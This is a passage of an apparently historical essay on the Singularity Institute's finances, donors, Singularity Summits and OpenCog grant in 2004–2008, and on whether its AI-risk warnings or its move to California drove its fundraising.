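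Donations rose more sharply in 2006, and so did the pay of the institute's officers. In 2004 the institute had been trying to raise $20,000 to support Yudkowsky, and by 2007 he was earning about $73,000. That estimate is based on the 2009 return, which lists his salary as $95,000. Yudkowsky explained that the payroll company had wrongly included a thirteenth month, so his yearly salary was about $88,000. He believed it had been roughly the same since 2008, when he received a 20% raise. According to interview notes in GiveWell (2011), the institute told the charity evaluator in February 2011 that he earned $80,000.

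Reinhart thought Yudkowsky could have earned a fair amount more as a programmer at a private company. But more importantly, Yudkowsky no longer depended on a yearly public appeal for his living expenses.

The institute ran surpluses in 2006 and 2007, then spent more than it took in during 2008, apparently using part of what it had saved in 2007. It went back to the short tax form for 2008, but the tax authority had temporarily raised the limit for that form to $1 million, so the change doesn't mean that the institute's income had fallen to its 2004 level.

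The table shows how much the institute depended on its largest donors at three points for which the figures are known.

| Period | Largest donors | Amount | Share of donations |
|---|---|---|---|
| March–April 2004 | Edwin Evans | $7,000 | 76% |
| December 2005–February 2006 (matching challenge only) | Peter Thiel | $100,000 | 50% |
| 2007 | Peter Thiel, Robert F. Zahra Jr and Brian Cartmell | $323,000 | Most of the year's total |

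The institute relied on three large donors rather than on Thiel alone. In 2007 Zahra gave almost as much as Thiel, whose gifts made up 39% of the three donors' total. Losing any one of them would have forced the institute to cut its work, but probably not to close.

### The programme of 2007 and 2008

The institute spent much of the new money on outreach. In 2007 it started a blog and a series of interviews, which it expanded the following year. It also ran the second Singularity Summit, at the Palace of Fine Arts in San Francisco. *SIAI—An Examination* gives the summit's cost as $101,577, more than the institute's whole income in 2004.

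Tickets to the 2007 Singularity Summit cost $50, which Emerson (2007) called low for such an event in *The Singularity Summit 2007, September 8th-9th, San Francisco, CA*. Reinhart wrote that the Summits were free until 2008, but Reinhart's own figures support the $50 price, since the institute first reported Summit income in 2007. The institute would have had to sell more than 2,000 tickets at $50 to cover the cost, so the price was evidently not meant to make money. The Summit first produced a surplus in 2010.

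The main change in the institute's research came in 2007, when it appointed Ben Goertzel director of research. He already ran an AI company, Novamente, and had his own design for a general AI. In 2008 the institute gave a grant to start OpenCog, an open-source project based on that design, and Novamente donated software and plans it had developed since 2001. That summer, Google paid for eleven interns to work on OpenCog through its Summer of Code, which supports students working on open-source projects. The institute began its own summer intern programme the same year, which may have overlapped with Google's.

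Goertzel's title, "director of research", was misleading. According to Timelines, his work at the institute was limited to OpenCog and related projects, so he did not direct Yudkowsky's work. The institute therefore had two research programmes with different ideas about how to proceed. Goertzel's interns were writing code, while Yudkowsky was writing essays on rationality and had not started to build an AI.

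OpenCog is hard to reconcile with the institute's 2004 policy of waiting for proof of a good result before starting a dangerous project. Nobody had produced such a proof by 2008, and OpenCog was meant to lead to a general AI. Its code was also public, so the institute could not have kept a careless group from using it. The institute could have replied that the project was too undeveloped to be dangerous, which was almost certainly true, but that defence is awkward because the grant makes most sense if the project had some chance of succeeding. The institute may have hoped that work on a real system would teach researchers how to make one safe, or the policy may no longer have had much influence on its decisions.

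The arrangement did not last. Emerson left in early 2009, the institute gave OpenCog less attention, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

By 2007 the institute had reached the funding level of the Plan's short-term stage, which Yudkowsky had expected to pay for at least two full-time programmers. But the institute was spending a large part of that money on a conference, and the programmers on the one AI project it supported were mostly following Goertzel's design.

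### Did the warning bring the money?

The institute held the first Summit at Stanford in May 2006, three months after Thiel's challenge had ended, so the Summits cannot explain his first support. His support was more likely a cause of the Summits than a result, since he and Kurzweil helped to start them. The Summits may have helped the institute find or keep other donors, such as Zahra and Cartmell, but only if those two first became interested in 2006 or later.

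The move to California is a more likely cause of the institute's rise in income than the warnings it published. The institute moved to be near donors and supporters, its income rose by at least a third in the same year, and a Silicon Valley millionaire was matching gifts by the end of that year. It had published warnings of various kinds since 2001 without attracting money on that scale, and if they had been enough by themselves, donations should have risen earlier.

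The warnings may still have mattered. The 2004 appeal was for Friendly AI research, and it beat its target. The 2005 Wikipedia article also described the institute's main donors as people worried about rogue AI. The warnings may also have needed a rich audience to bring in much money, in which case the move made them more effective at raising it. Zahra and Cartmell, for instance, gave in a year when the institute was asking for help with both the opportunity and the risk.

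I think the move and a full-time fundraiser explain more of the growth than the warning does. The evidence is mostly timing, which is weak evidence here because so much changed at once. Between March 2004 and February 2005, the institute hired Emerson, announced its safety policy, ran the Asimov campaign, recruited its advisers and moved across the country. A letter from Thiel explaining why he gave the first $100,000 would be better evidence than the yearly totals.
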